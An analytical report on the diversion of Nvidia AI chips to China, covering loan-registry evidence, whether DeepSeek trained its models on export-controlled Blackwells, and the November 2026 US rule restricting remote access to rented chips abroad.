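Reuters traced the financing inside China through a credit registry run by the central bank. Its report, published in The Straits Times as *Alice Huang-linked firms listed US$270 million in AI servers in China*, identifies up to 764 servers and modules worth $270 million, plus $31 million of networking equipment. Companies linked to Alice Huang's sister and husband, not Megaspeed, raised money against this equipment. The main one, Century Litong, was an Nvidia partner that rented out servers.

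Century Litong obtained up to 512 of the servers through five leasing arrangements between May and December 2024. In a finance lease, a leasing company buys equipment and rents it to the user for much of its working life. The user avoids paying the full price at the start, and the leasing company remains the legal owner. Because the user has the equipment, the leasing company registers the lease to keep the user from selling it or pledging it to a bank. An owner can also raise cash by selling its machines to a leasing company and renting them back, without moving them. A related company pledged the remaining 252 items, which the records call computing "modules", to Ping An Bank in April 2026 as security for an ordinary loan of $70 million.

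These records are good evidence that somebody financed particular machines, but poor evidence of when the machines arrived, since a company may pledge equipment it has owned for years. The totals may also count the same machine more than once, and they leave out anything that nobody borrowed against. One inventory at the Shanghai site listed more than 10,000 Nvidia ConnectX-7 networking cards. An eight-chip server commonly has about eight of these cards, one per chip, so 10,000 would be enough for around 1,250 servers, more than twice the number in Century Litong's leases.

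The records also don't establish whether the chips were legal or how they reached Shanghai. The lender writes each description and needs to include only enough detail to identify its property. One entry covered 128 servers with eight processors each and a total computing power of "989 PFLOPs", or 989,000 trillion operations a second. Divided among 1,024 processors, that is about 966 trillion each, close to the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion. The chips were therefore probably Hoppers, but they could have been H800s, which have the same peak speed and which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023.

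In November 2026, Shanghai Shuoyao pledged a rack to Shanghai Innovation Bank for a loan of 96 million yuan, and the filing included the rack's serial number. Bloomberg entered the number into a public warranty database and found that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* identifies the model as a GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell Ultra processors. It has never been legal to send Blackwells to China without a licence, so the type of chip nearly settles the question of legality. Shuoyao says that it is a service provider to Megaspeed and that their relationship is ordinary commercial cooperation.

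The serial number could also help identify the rack's route, because Gigabyte should know who first bought it. Gigabyte refused to tell Bloomberg, but BIS has a much better chance of getting an answer. BIS could then ask each successive buyer where the rack went next, until one could not account for it. Regularly searching the registry for Nvidia model names and serial numbers would be cheap, and it works even when servers are in boxes or offline, where Nvidia's tracking software cannot help. But lenders could easily respond by writing vaguer descriptions. Another company at the same site disclosed 32 H200 servers without serial numbers, and Bloomberg had no equivalent way to trace them.

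### Why American investment rules miss these lenders

US rules on investment in Chinese AI cover American money. The Treasury's outbound investment rule took effect on 2 January 2025, under an executive order that President Biden signed in August 2023. It applies to American citizens, residents and companies, and requires them to take reasonable steps to keep foreign subsidiaries they control out of prohibited deals. The Treasury wanted to keep American investors from giving Chinese developers money and, perhaps more importantly, the contacts and management help that often come with it.

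The rule sorts AI developers partly by the computing power used to train their models:

| Chinese company's AI system | What an American investor must do |
|---|---|
| Trained with more than 10^25 operations | Stay out |
| Trained with more than 10^24 operations, mainly on biological sequence data | Stay out |
| Intended for military, government-intelligence or mass-surveillance use | Stay out |
| Trained with more than 10^23 operations, and in none of the rows above | Notify the Treasury within 30 days of completing the deal |

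At 40% utilisation, about 33 H100s could perform 10^23 operations in 90 days, so the notification threshold applies even to quite small developers. The ban starts at 100 times as many operations. If all 86,000 of the processors that Nvidia catalogued at Megaspeed's sites were H100s, they could reach that level in about three and a half days.

Congress wrote the programme into law in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the defence bill that President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The act extends the restrictions beyond China to Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela under the Maduro government, and adds hypersonic weapons to the technologies they cover. It gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write the new regulations.

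None of this would have applied to the financing of Megaspeed. Apex, a Singapore company with a Chinese parent, was putting Chinese money into a business outside China that bought American goods. The lenders in Shanghai were Chinese companies financing other Chinese companies. No American invested in either case, so nobody had to notify the Treasury. Even an American bank could have made an ordinary loan, because the rule covers debt only when it carries rights typical of a shareholder, such as a share of the profits or a board seat.

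The rule also exempts publicly traded shares. It bars Americans from investing in a private Chinese start-up that is training a model with 10^25 operations, but not from buying Alibaba shares on the New York Stock Exchange.

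## DeepSeek: what can be known about training on banned chips

A loan register or a customs file can show that banned chips reached China, but not what anyone did with them. DeepSeek, based in Hangzhou, is the developer most often accused of using diverted chips to train a leading model. It shook markets in early 2025 with models that rivalled some of the best American ones. It publishes long technical reports and lets anyone download its models' weights, so outsiders can check more of its account than they could for a company that keeps its models private.

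### V3: a run that legal chips could do

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024. The company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) puts the full training at 2.788 million chip-hours on a cluster of 2,048 H800s. Pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge body of general text, took 2.664 million of those hours. Chinese companies could legally buy the H800 until October 2023.

These figures pass a simple check. V3 has 671 billion parameters (another word for its weights) but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, which is a word or part of a word. Training takes about six operations per active parameter per token: two to make a prediction and four to work out the corrections. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so pre-training needed about

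6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

By the training-compute formula, 2,048 H800s, each running at its 16-bit peak of 989 trillion operations a second, could perform 9.5 × 10^24 operations in 54 days. DeepSeek therefore needed about 35% utilisation, which is ordinary. It also did much of the work in the faster 8-bit format, which gave it spare capacity.

Some people still found the total suspiciously low. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares it with the 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many, that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B, a model of similar or lower quality. V3's design explains most of that gap, because Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, 11 times V3's 37 billion, and the two models were trained on similar amounts of text.

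The calculation shows that DeepSeek could have trained V3 on legal chips, but not that it did. An H100 has the same peak speed as an H800, so the calculation would give the same result for a cluster of banned H100s. Anyone can count V3's parameters in the published weights, but the only source for the number of training tokens and the type of chip is DeepSeek itself.

### What the final run leaves out

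DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour, and said this excluded earlier research and experiments. The Russian technology site CNews reported in *Невзирая на санкции и запреты* (2026) that DeepSeek later put the cost of training its R1 model, mainly on H800s, at $294,000. R1 started from V3, so the $294,000 excludes the cost of training V3.

A laboratory tries many designs before choosing one, and some of its runs fail. If DeepSeek's experiments took three times as much computing as V3's final run and had to be done in the same two months, the company would have needed more than 8,000 chips instead of 2,048.

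Serving customers can take even more computation. TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT* puts the traffic on DeepSeek's production clusters at 155 trillion tokens a day in late 2026. Running a model takes about two operations per active parameter per token. Even if DeepSeek reused stored results for nine-tenths of those tokens and processed the rest with a model with 13 billion active parameters, the size of its small V4-Flash, it would need about 4 × 10^23 operations a day. At that rate, serving would use as much computation as all of V3's pre-training in just over eight days.

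So DeepSeek could truthfully report a final run on legal chips and still depend on smuggled ones for everything else. It wanted more chips than it could buy. Its chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the difficulty and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". According to CNews, press reports in June 2025 blamed a shortage of Nvidia chips for delays to DeepSeek's next model. The shortage gave DeepSeek a motive to use smuggled chips, but many other Chinese companies had the same motive.

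### The accusations and the replies

A report by the House of Representatives' China committee had already accused DeepSeek of breaking export rules. In December 2025, The Information's *DeepSeek is Using Banned Nvidia Chips in Race to Build Next Model* made a much more specific allegation, reporting that the company was developing its next major model on several thousand Blackwell chips. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) summarises the alleged route. Data centres in countries where the sale was lawful installed the chips, and companies that develop server equipment inspected them. Smugglers then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. The sources were anonymous, and the countries were not identified.

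DeepSeek did not respond. Nvidia told The Information that it had seen no evidence of such smuggling, which it said "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). Such smuggling looked more plausible three months later, when prosecutors accused the Super Micro group of filling warehouses with dummy servers. The route described to The Information would have been simpler than using dummies, since inspectors would have seen real, working chips before anyone moved them.

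DeepSeek had a technical reason to want Nvidia's Blackwell chips, according to The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly using thousands of smuggled Nvidia chips for AI training*. Blackwells contain circuits that speed up sparse attention, a technique DeepSeek uses to reduce running costs. The company probably also had a stock of older A100s and Hoppers, and had reportedly struggled with Huawei's chips.

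On 23 February 2026, a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its forthcoming model on Blackwells, which were probably in its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official expected DeepSeek to remove technical signs that it had used American chips, but would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek had got the chips. The Telegraph India's *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* reports the responses. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not answer. Neither the Chinese embassy in Washington nor the foreign ministry denied the specific claim. The embassy objected to "overstretching the concept of national security", and a ministry spokesperson said the ministry was not aware of the circumstances.

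The official named a type of chip and a region about the size of France and Spain combined, but gave no quantity, supplier or date. The White House was more specific about another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI. In July its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used GB300s in Thailand.

*US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the administration was holding back more than 100 additions to the Entity List, including DeepSeek, that an interagency panel had approved. The panel's vote suggests that officials from several agencies took the case against DeepSeek seriously. But it is weak evidence that DeepSeek trained on banned chips, because the government can list a company for other reasons, such as military links, and needs far less proof than a criminal court would.

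### Hardware traces in the weights

The first public technical evidence came on 12 November 2026, when Unemployment Labs published *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*. In it, Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, described a way to infer the type of chip used to train a model from the model's published weights.

Before training begins, software fills a model with random-looking starting values generated from a number called a seed. The same seed always gives the same sequence. The chip divides this work among its processing units. A B200 or B300 has 148 of these units, a GB200 or GB300 has 152, and Hopper chips have fewer. The number of units affects where each value ends up. In *DeepSeek AI Model Files Point to Training on Nvidia Blackwell Chips*, Kasanmascheff repeats DePue's simplified example, in which the first of 48 workers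 fills positions 1, 49 and 97, but the first of 40 fills positions 1, 41 and 81.

Training changes most of the starting values but leaves some unchanged, such as those for symbols that never occurred in the training data. DePue searched about six trillion combinations of seed and layout for any that would reproduce the unchanged values.

DeepSeek released two V4 models in April 2026, the large V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. DePue recovered the same seed from V3 and V4-Flash, then ran the standard software on real chips. An H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving values in V3, according to a Russian report, *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026). A B300 reproduced, bit for bit, 445 of the 469 rows of weights he had selected from V4-Flash. Neither chip could reproduce the other model's values. He also tried the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed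 their hardware, and it was right every time.

One other chip could leave the same pattern. AMD's MI300X has 304 processing units, and DePue could imitate a Blackwell by switching off about half of them. But Nvidia and AMD chips round some numbers differently. In V4-Flash, he found 377 surviving values that the two would round differently, of which 363 matched Nvidia's result and none matched AMD's. This test could not rule out AMD for V4-Pro, whose layout matches a GB200 or GB300. However, a developer would have little reason to disable half of each chip, and the export rules restrict the MI300X too.

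By mid-November, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, whom DePue did not name, had checked his results. No outsider had yet repeated all the tests on physical chips, and his public code did not cover V4-Pro, according to the Vietnamese outlet Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

The match with V4-Flash is very good evidence that DeepSeek had access to Blackwells. It also supports the earlier accusations, because The Information and the American official had both named Blackwell before DeepSeek released V4. The official was apparently wrong that DeepSeek would remove every trace, presumably because DeepSeek did not know this one existed.

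The evidence about training itself is weaker. DeepSeek could have created the starting values on a few Blackwells and trained on something else, although a developer would normally do both on the same cluster. Assuming DeepSeek trained V4-Pro on Blackwells, DePue estimates that it used 2,000–2,500 of them for two to three months, with a range of 750 to 6,000 chips. But DeepSeek did not need Blackwells for a run of this size. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company's technical report, reports that V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. That comes to 9.7 × 10^24 operations by the same formula. At the utilisation DeepSeek achieved with V3, its old cluster of 2,048 H800s could have done that in just over five months.

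The weights also don't show where the chips were or who owned them. Renting Blackwells in a foreign data centre was generally lawful when DeepSeek trained V4. In June, *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported officials' fears that Chinese companies had also used a gap in the rules to acquire Blackwells through subsidiaries abroad. V4-Pro's match with the GB200 or GB300 is slight evidence that it was trained abroad, because Nvidia sells these chips mainly in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne and need liquid cooling. These racks are harder to smuggle than an eight-chip server, but the GB300 rack that Bloomberg traced to Shanghai shows that it is possible.

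### Huawei chips and the later models

DePue recovered no trace from V4.1-Flash, a later DeepSeek model. DeepSeek may have trained it on Huawei chips, set its starting values differently, or removed the evidence. DeepSeek was not reacting to DePue's work, because the model was already out in October. Other developers will probably react now. Replacing the unused values before releasing a model would take almost no effort, so the method may work best on models that people have already downloaded.

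DeepSeek certainly uses Huawei chips to serve customers. On 1 December 2026 it released the code it uses to run V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). The newest of these, the Ascend 950, was already handling a lot of live traffic. DeepSeek calculated that one chip earned 118 yuan ($17.60) an hour at off-peak prices. This was about 37% of what an unnamed competing chip earned, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速*.

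TecnoAndroid identifies the competitor as a Blackwell-class Nvidia card. If that is right, DeepSeek has published operating figures for a chip that nobody may sell to it without a licence. *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code for Huawei's Ascend*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, notes that the released code also supports Nvidia's SM100 chips, a family of Blackwells. DeepSeek may have added that support only for foreign users of the code. Earnings measured in DeepSeek's own service would be stronger evidence that it has used Blackwells, although it could have rented them abroad.

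Huawei's chips are better suited to running models for users, where memory speed matters most, than to training them. By TecnoAndroid's figures, the version DeepSeek uses has half the memory bandwidth of a GB200 but only 17% of its peak 8-bit speed. DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips does not show that it has stopped needing banned ones, because each Huawei chip used to serve customers can free an Nvidia chip for training. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) judged in October that DeepSeek still could not buy the computing it needed. They expected it to rely mainly on Huawei by 2028, or perhaps 2027.

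### What outsiders can observe

A developer that does not publish its model's weights can still leave other kinds of evidence. Most of these can help show that a training run took place, but far fewer can show whether the chips were lawful or diverted.

| Evidence | What it can show | Can it separate lawful from diverted chips? |
|---|---|---|
| Power use | Whether a site is running, and roughly how many chips it could hold | No: an H800 and an H100 draw about the same power |
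| Satellite images | Buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and when they appeared | No: the chips are indoors |
| Network equipment | The size of a cluster, and the chip model if a server is visible online | Only if it reveals a chip that was never legal at that location |
| Procurement notices | Buyer, model, quantity and date | Often, if the notice names the chip |
| Published technical details | The size of a run and sometimes the type of chip | Partly: they rarely show where the chips were or who sold them |
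| Staff accounts | The chips, the site, the supplier and what the chips were for | Yes, if documents support them |

Power use is more helpful for detecting the largest clusters than for detecting DeepSeek's published runs. At about 10 kilowatts per eight-chip server, V3's 2,048 chips needed roughly 2.6 megawatts plus cooling, while a site the size of xAI's Colossus needs more than a hundred times as much. A few megawatts would be easy to miss inside a large commercial data centre. Detailed meter readings might still reveal training, because the load rises and falls as thousands of chips pause together to exchange results. Serving a model to customers produces a smoother load that follows the time of day.

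Network evidence can identify a chip precisely without showing who is using it. The Vanguard's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips* mentions B300s visible on China Telecom's network. If they were in China, that would be strong evidence of diversion. But China Telecom also operates abroad, so an investigator would have to confirm the chips' location first, and then find out who was using the servers.

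Procurement notices name the buyer, which is how C4ADS found restricted chips at Chinese universities, but a private company such as DeepSeek has no general duty to publish what it buys. Developers also often disclose little about their hardware. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed*, an audit of popular open models, found no public indication of which chips were used to train more than 40% of them.

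An employee could fill most of these gaps, because the people who install a cluster know what is in it and usually where it came from. The Information's sources may have been such people. But readers cannot verify an anonymous account, and an employee in China who handed over records would take a serious risk.

### What would settle the question

The most important missing fact about V4 is where the chips used to train it were located. The United States has never approved Blackwell sales to China, so if DeepSeek trained V4 in Inner Mongolia, as the American official believed, somebody almost certainly broke the export rules to get the chips there. If the chips were in Malaysia or Thailand, DeepSeek may have rented them like any other customer.

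The cluster's records could show whether DeepSeek trained on banned chips. Training software normally logs which machines took part in a run and when. With those logs and the machines' serial numbers, investigators could trace the chips from buyer to buyer, as BIS could with the Shanghai rack. DeepSeek could clear itself with a rental contract and matching logs from a foreign data centre. The US government could also publish the intelligence that pointed it to Inner Mongolia, though it may not want to reveal its sources and methods.

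Checking DeepSeek's account of V3 would require different evidence, because no one can tell from the model's weights whether it was trained on legal H800s or banned H100s. Only serial numbers and purchase records from before the October 2023 rule would show that the 2,048 chips were the H800s DeepSeek described.

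## Rented computing abroad and the November 2026 rule

A Chinese company can train a model on Nvidia's best chips without importing them, by renting them in Malaysia or Singapore. It sends its data over the internet and gets the finished weights back the same way. Lawyers call this remote access, and until 19 November 2026 it was generally legal no matter how many chips the customer used.

### Why renting was legal

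Export controls traditionally apply to goods, software and technology that one party sends to another. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had advised that a cloud provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". Selling computing power was therefore not an export.

The 2023 licence requirement follows the parent company, so a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy servers. BIS repeated this rule in guidance in May 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig (2026). But a Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could buy the same servers without a licence and then rent them to Alibaba, ByteDance or Tencent. Megaspeed advertised such services on its website, according to Chen's *Forget tariffs. New US chip rules are the bigger concern*.

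Tighter controls on shipments make renting chips abroad more attractive. At April 2026 prices, a data centre in Johor that bought a B300 server at the American price could mark up its hardware costs by about 80% and still match the price of a smuggled server. Its customer would also avoid the risk of losing a shipment at the border. Whenever enforcement pushes up the black-market price, foreign data centres can charge more.

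BIS first responded with a policy statement in May 2025, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. It warned suppliers that selling chips to a cloud provider that trains models for companies based in China or other arms-embargoed countries was a red flag for weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence uses. BIS also said it might put a foreign company on the Entity List for training a model that could support those uses. A supplier that asked questions and got believable answers could still go ahead, so renting chips to train a shopping assistant remained legal. In January 2026 BIS began requiring applicants for the H200s it was prepared to license to list any remote users in China and seven other countries or territories, according to the Federal Register (2026).

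That same month the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control cloud access to chips. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, had told Congress that the cloud gave China "a real tool to sidestep" the restrictions, according to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*. The bill has not become law. BIS had lobbied for it, apparently because it thought it needed the authority, but the administration went ahead without it in November.

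### What the rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Agencies rarely announce that others wrote their rules, and WilmerHale sees this as a sign of disagreement within the government.

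The rule controls renting by requiring licences for the hardware. Anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers an advanced AI chip needs a licence if they know it is going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives certain foreign companies access to more than 12 million TPP. These are companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia, Iran or North Korea. The total is the sum of the chips' individual TPPs. BIS decides each application case by case.

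A data centre may also need a licence for chips it already has, even if it is American-owned. If it bought the chips lawfully and later rents too many to a Chinese customer, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer even though the chips have not moved. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that this applies to whoever has the equipment, including an operator that had no part in importing it.

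Operators that were already supplying a "significant volume" of computing to such companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Applying by then is not enough. Operators that keep supplying it without a licence face "future export restrictions", which could cut off their supply of new chips.

The limit also covers computing supplied to an intermediary, such as a Japanese customer that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them or only provides it with models. An operator also cannot avoid the limit by dividing the chips among its own buildings, because BIS counts "linked data centres" together. These are sites connected, physically or digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and replicate data.

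Suppliers have to find out how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether people or companies in the restricted countries directly or indirectly own or control any of them. They should keep records of the answers (National Law Review, 2026). If the data centre cannot or will not give enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows about a prohibited use unless the supplier resolves the doubt before shipping. When no licence is needed, the supplier must still warn the recipient that a later change of use could require one, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

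The exemption for "commercial recommender systems" lets Chinese retailers and social media companies keep renting chips to rank products or videos. The arrangement must be reported to BIS, and the system must do nothing else. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the exemption excludes any system that generates text, images, audio, video or software. An operator may find this hard to police, because the same chips can train a language model when they aren't ranking videos.

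A separate part of the rule requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, whatever their intended use. Recipients headquartered in the United States, or with an ultimate parent there, are exempt if the supplier reports the parties, product, quantity and destination each month. The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. A licence may be required, but BIS presumes approval, and transactions involving only certain preapproved companies are exempt, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). An Emirati data centre that rents to Chinese companies is still subject to the 12 million limit.

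The table applies the rule to some invented cases.

| Case | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| A Thai company buys 100 H100s for its own research | Yes, because of the destination |
| An American cloud company sends 100 H100s to its own site in Malaysia | No, if the supplier files monthly reports |
| A German data centre rents 500 H100s to a Chinese company | No: about 7.9 million TPP |
| The same data centre rents it 1,000 H100s | Yes: about 15.8 million TPP |
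| A Japanese company rents 1,000 H100s in Germany to train a model for a Chinese one | Yes |
| A Chinese retailer rents 5,000 H100s in Germany only to rank products | No, if BIS receives a report |

### How much computing the threshold allows

Dividing the limit by the TPP of an H100 gives

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s

The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a similar figure of about 750 from TechCrunch. Running at 40% of their peak 16-bit speed for 90 days, 758 H100s would perform

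758 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 2.3 × 10^24 operations

The limit applies to how many chips a company can use at once, so a patient customer could complete a larger run by renting for longer. The table shows how long some larger runs would take at the same rate.

| Training run | Operations | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3, pre-training | 3.3 × 10^24 | about 4 months |
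| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 9.7 × 10^24 | about a year |
| A run ten times the EU's systemic-risk threshold | 10^26 | over 10 years |

A Chinese company could therefore still train something like V3, a leading model of late 2024, in one rented data centre without a licence. It could do so faster by using 8-bit numbers. But it could not keep up with the largest developers. Even if every chip at xAI's Colossus site in June 2025 had been only an H100, the site could have performed about 7 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, 300 times what the threshold allows.

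Smaller jobs fit easily on 758 H100s. At $2 a chip-hour, DeepSeek's reported cost of turning V3 into R1 would pay for 147,000 chip-hours, or about eight days on all 758 chips. Running a popular model for customers takes far more computing. DeepSeek's daily traffic in late 2026, roughly estimated at 4 × 10^23 operations, is about 15 times what 758 H100s could do in a day at the same utilisation.

The limit also depends on the type of chip. It allows 333 B200s, which can do as much 8-bit work as 758 H100s. But it allows only 222 B300s, because their TPP reflects their 4-bit speed, and together they can do about a third less 8-bit work than the B200s. A customer who wanted to train the largest possible model would do better to rent the older chips.

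WilmerHale calls the threshold notably low. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let exporters send a buyer 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). But that allowance was for ordinary buyers, and the new limit applies only to computing for companies from embargoed countries. A limit of 12 million seems reasonable for its stated purpose of keeping those companies from training advanced models. It will also become stricter relative to the best models if frontier training runs keep growing.

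### Splitting orders, hidden owners and missing records

The easiest way around the limit is to rent from several providers. A Chinese company could rent enough H100s for a 90-day run of 10^25 operations from five unconnected data centres without exceeding the limit at any of them. For a run of 10^26 operations in the same time, it would need 43 data centres.

Splitting chips between sites works badly for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results and connections between distant sites are slow. Connecting the sites well enough might also make them "linked" under the rule. But an operator that rents out 700 chips may not know that its customer has connected them to someone else's, and the licence requirement depends on what the operator knows. Other work needs no connection between sites, so a company can test one design in Johor and another in Jakarta, or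 serve customers from both. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training to China and run finished models overseas, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

It is also unclear whether BIS adds up the chips that one data centre rents to different Chinese customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. If BIS does not, a single site could serve 20 Chinese companies with 700 H100s each without a licence. If it does, a site with ten small Chinese customers might need a licence even though none of them could train much. Adding them up would be safer, because otherwise one company could rent through several shell companies.

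Hidden ownership is a harder problem. The new rule covers control as well as ownership, so a supplier now has more reason to look for a pledge like the one Megaspeed's main subsidiary gave to Apex. But the presumption of knowledge only helps when a data centre refuses to answer or has no records, and a well-prepared front company will have answers and forged papers to support them.

BIS also depends on foreign operators for much of its information, and these operators earn money from the customers they are supposed to check. Some are colocation companies, which provide the building, power and cooling while tenants bring their own servers. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, said these companies may know little about the final users and that confidentiality agreements bind most operators, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026).

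Rented chips are easier for investigators to track than smuggled ones. A smuggler is paid once, but a cloud provider bills customers for as long as they use the chips, so there is a record of how many each customer used and for how long. BIS could require access to these bills as a condition of every licence and compare them with the number of chips on the site. If a data centre has 8,000 chips running but can produce bills for only 3,000, it should have to explain who is using the rest. BIS can also ask a cloud provider to cut off a customer the same day, which it cannot do once a server has been smuggled to Shenzhen.

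### How Singapore and Malaysia responded

Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue had long attracted suspicion. Customers billed there accounted for 22% of revenue in the third quarter of 2024, but products shipped there accounted for less than 1%, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. A company can buy through its Singapore office and have the servers sent straight to Malaysia or elsewhere, so the gap alone is not evidence of smuggling.

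Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said on 17 November that Singapore could manage the effect on trade passing through it, and was more worried about chips for its own companies and data centres. He offered to help American officials carry out checks, as Singapore had done when BIS visited Megaspeed in June 2025. He said of the chips inside the country, "We know exactly how they are deployed", according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*. But he said Singapore would not enforce other countries' export controls.

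The offer is useful but covers only the small share of chips that reach Singapore. For the rest, Singapore could help most by providing the paperwork, since the companies that place the orders are there. Singapore's home affairs ministry, however, complained that the US Justice Department and FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*.

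Malaysia has more data centres to watch, with 55 of its 117 approved projects operating in November 2026. In July 2025 the government began requiring permits to move high-performance American AI chips out of or through the country, a policy that The Decoder's *Malaysia tightens grip on US AI chip shipments* describes as an extension of the American controls. On 12 November 2026 the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced a law that would make data centres disclose their electricity use and the number of chips they import, according to Reuters' *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). The government expects to present the bill to parliament in 2027, probably too late to help with the February deadline.

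After the rule took effect, Johari's ministry still had no details from operators about their Chinese customers. He told operators to comply but was waiting for Washington to clarify what it wanted. He has been inconsistent about smuggling. On 12 November he said that some companies had rented space in Malaysian data centres, imported chips and later re-exported them, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026). Six days later he said that Malaysia had received no evidence of tenants re-exporting chips in breach of American rules, according to Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*.

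The planned disclosures would help only a little. Import figures show how many chips arrived, not how many are still there, and Tom's Hardware argued that it is virtually impossible to work out that number from electricity use. Malaysia should require serial numbers too. The plan will also make operators pay for electricity capacity that they reserve but do not use. This may help, because it makes it more expensive to maintain a half-empty data centre as cover for chips that have gone elsewhere.

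### Objections and first effects

Much of the early criticism came from law firms that advise the industry, and it mostly concerned uncertainty. The rule does not define the "significant volume" that triggers the February deadline, though A&O Shearman thinks it reasonable to assume that anything above 12 million TPP counts. Operators may need to rewrite contracts to find out who their customers' customers are. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, but the rule applies in the meantime. WilmerHale also doubts whether existing law lets BIS impose the whole rule, given the earlier guidance and the unpassed bill.

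BIS now says that the old rules always required exporters to have a licence if a Chinese company indirectly bought the chips or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It adds that companies that broke this requirement should report themselves. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims "contestable". If BIS is right, some rentals that were widely treated as legal broke the old rules.

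Nvidia may have had a similar test in mind shortly before the rule came out. It told data-centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*. A data centre could meet that limit and still exceed the new threshold. With 10,000 H100s, it could rent 4,900 to Chinese customers, more than six times what BIS allows without a licence.

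Southeast Asian operators have a reasonable complaint about competition, since they now need a licence for every shipment while American companies building nearby do not. Analysts at Kenanga Investment Bank expect demand for Malaysian data centres to remain strong but shift towards American customers and operators without links to China, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) warns those who finance foreign data centres that the rule may affect them too, because a borrower could lose its biggest customer in February. China's foreign ministry called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction".

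AIAIAI.FYI reports that by early December SemiAnalysis had counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the rule. Some of the delayed business may return if BIS grants licences. B300 rents inside China also rose after the rule, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving foreign data centres and looking for chips at home.

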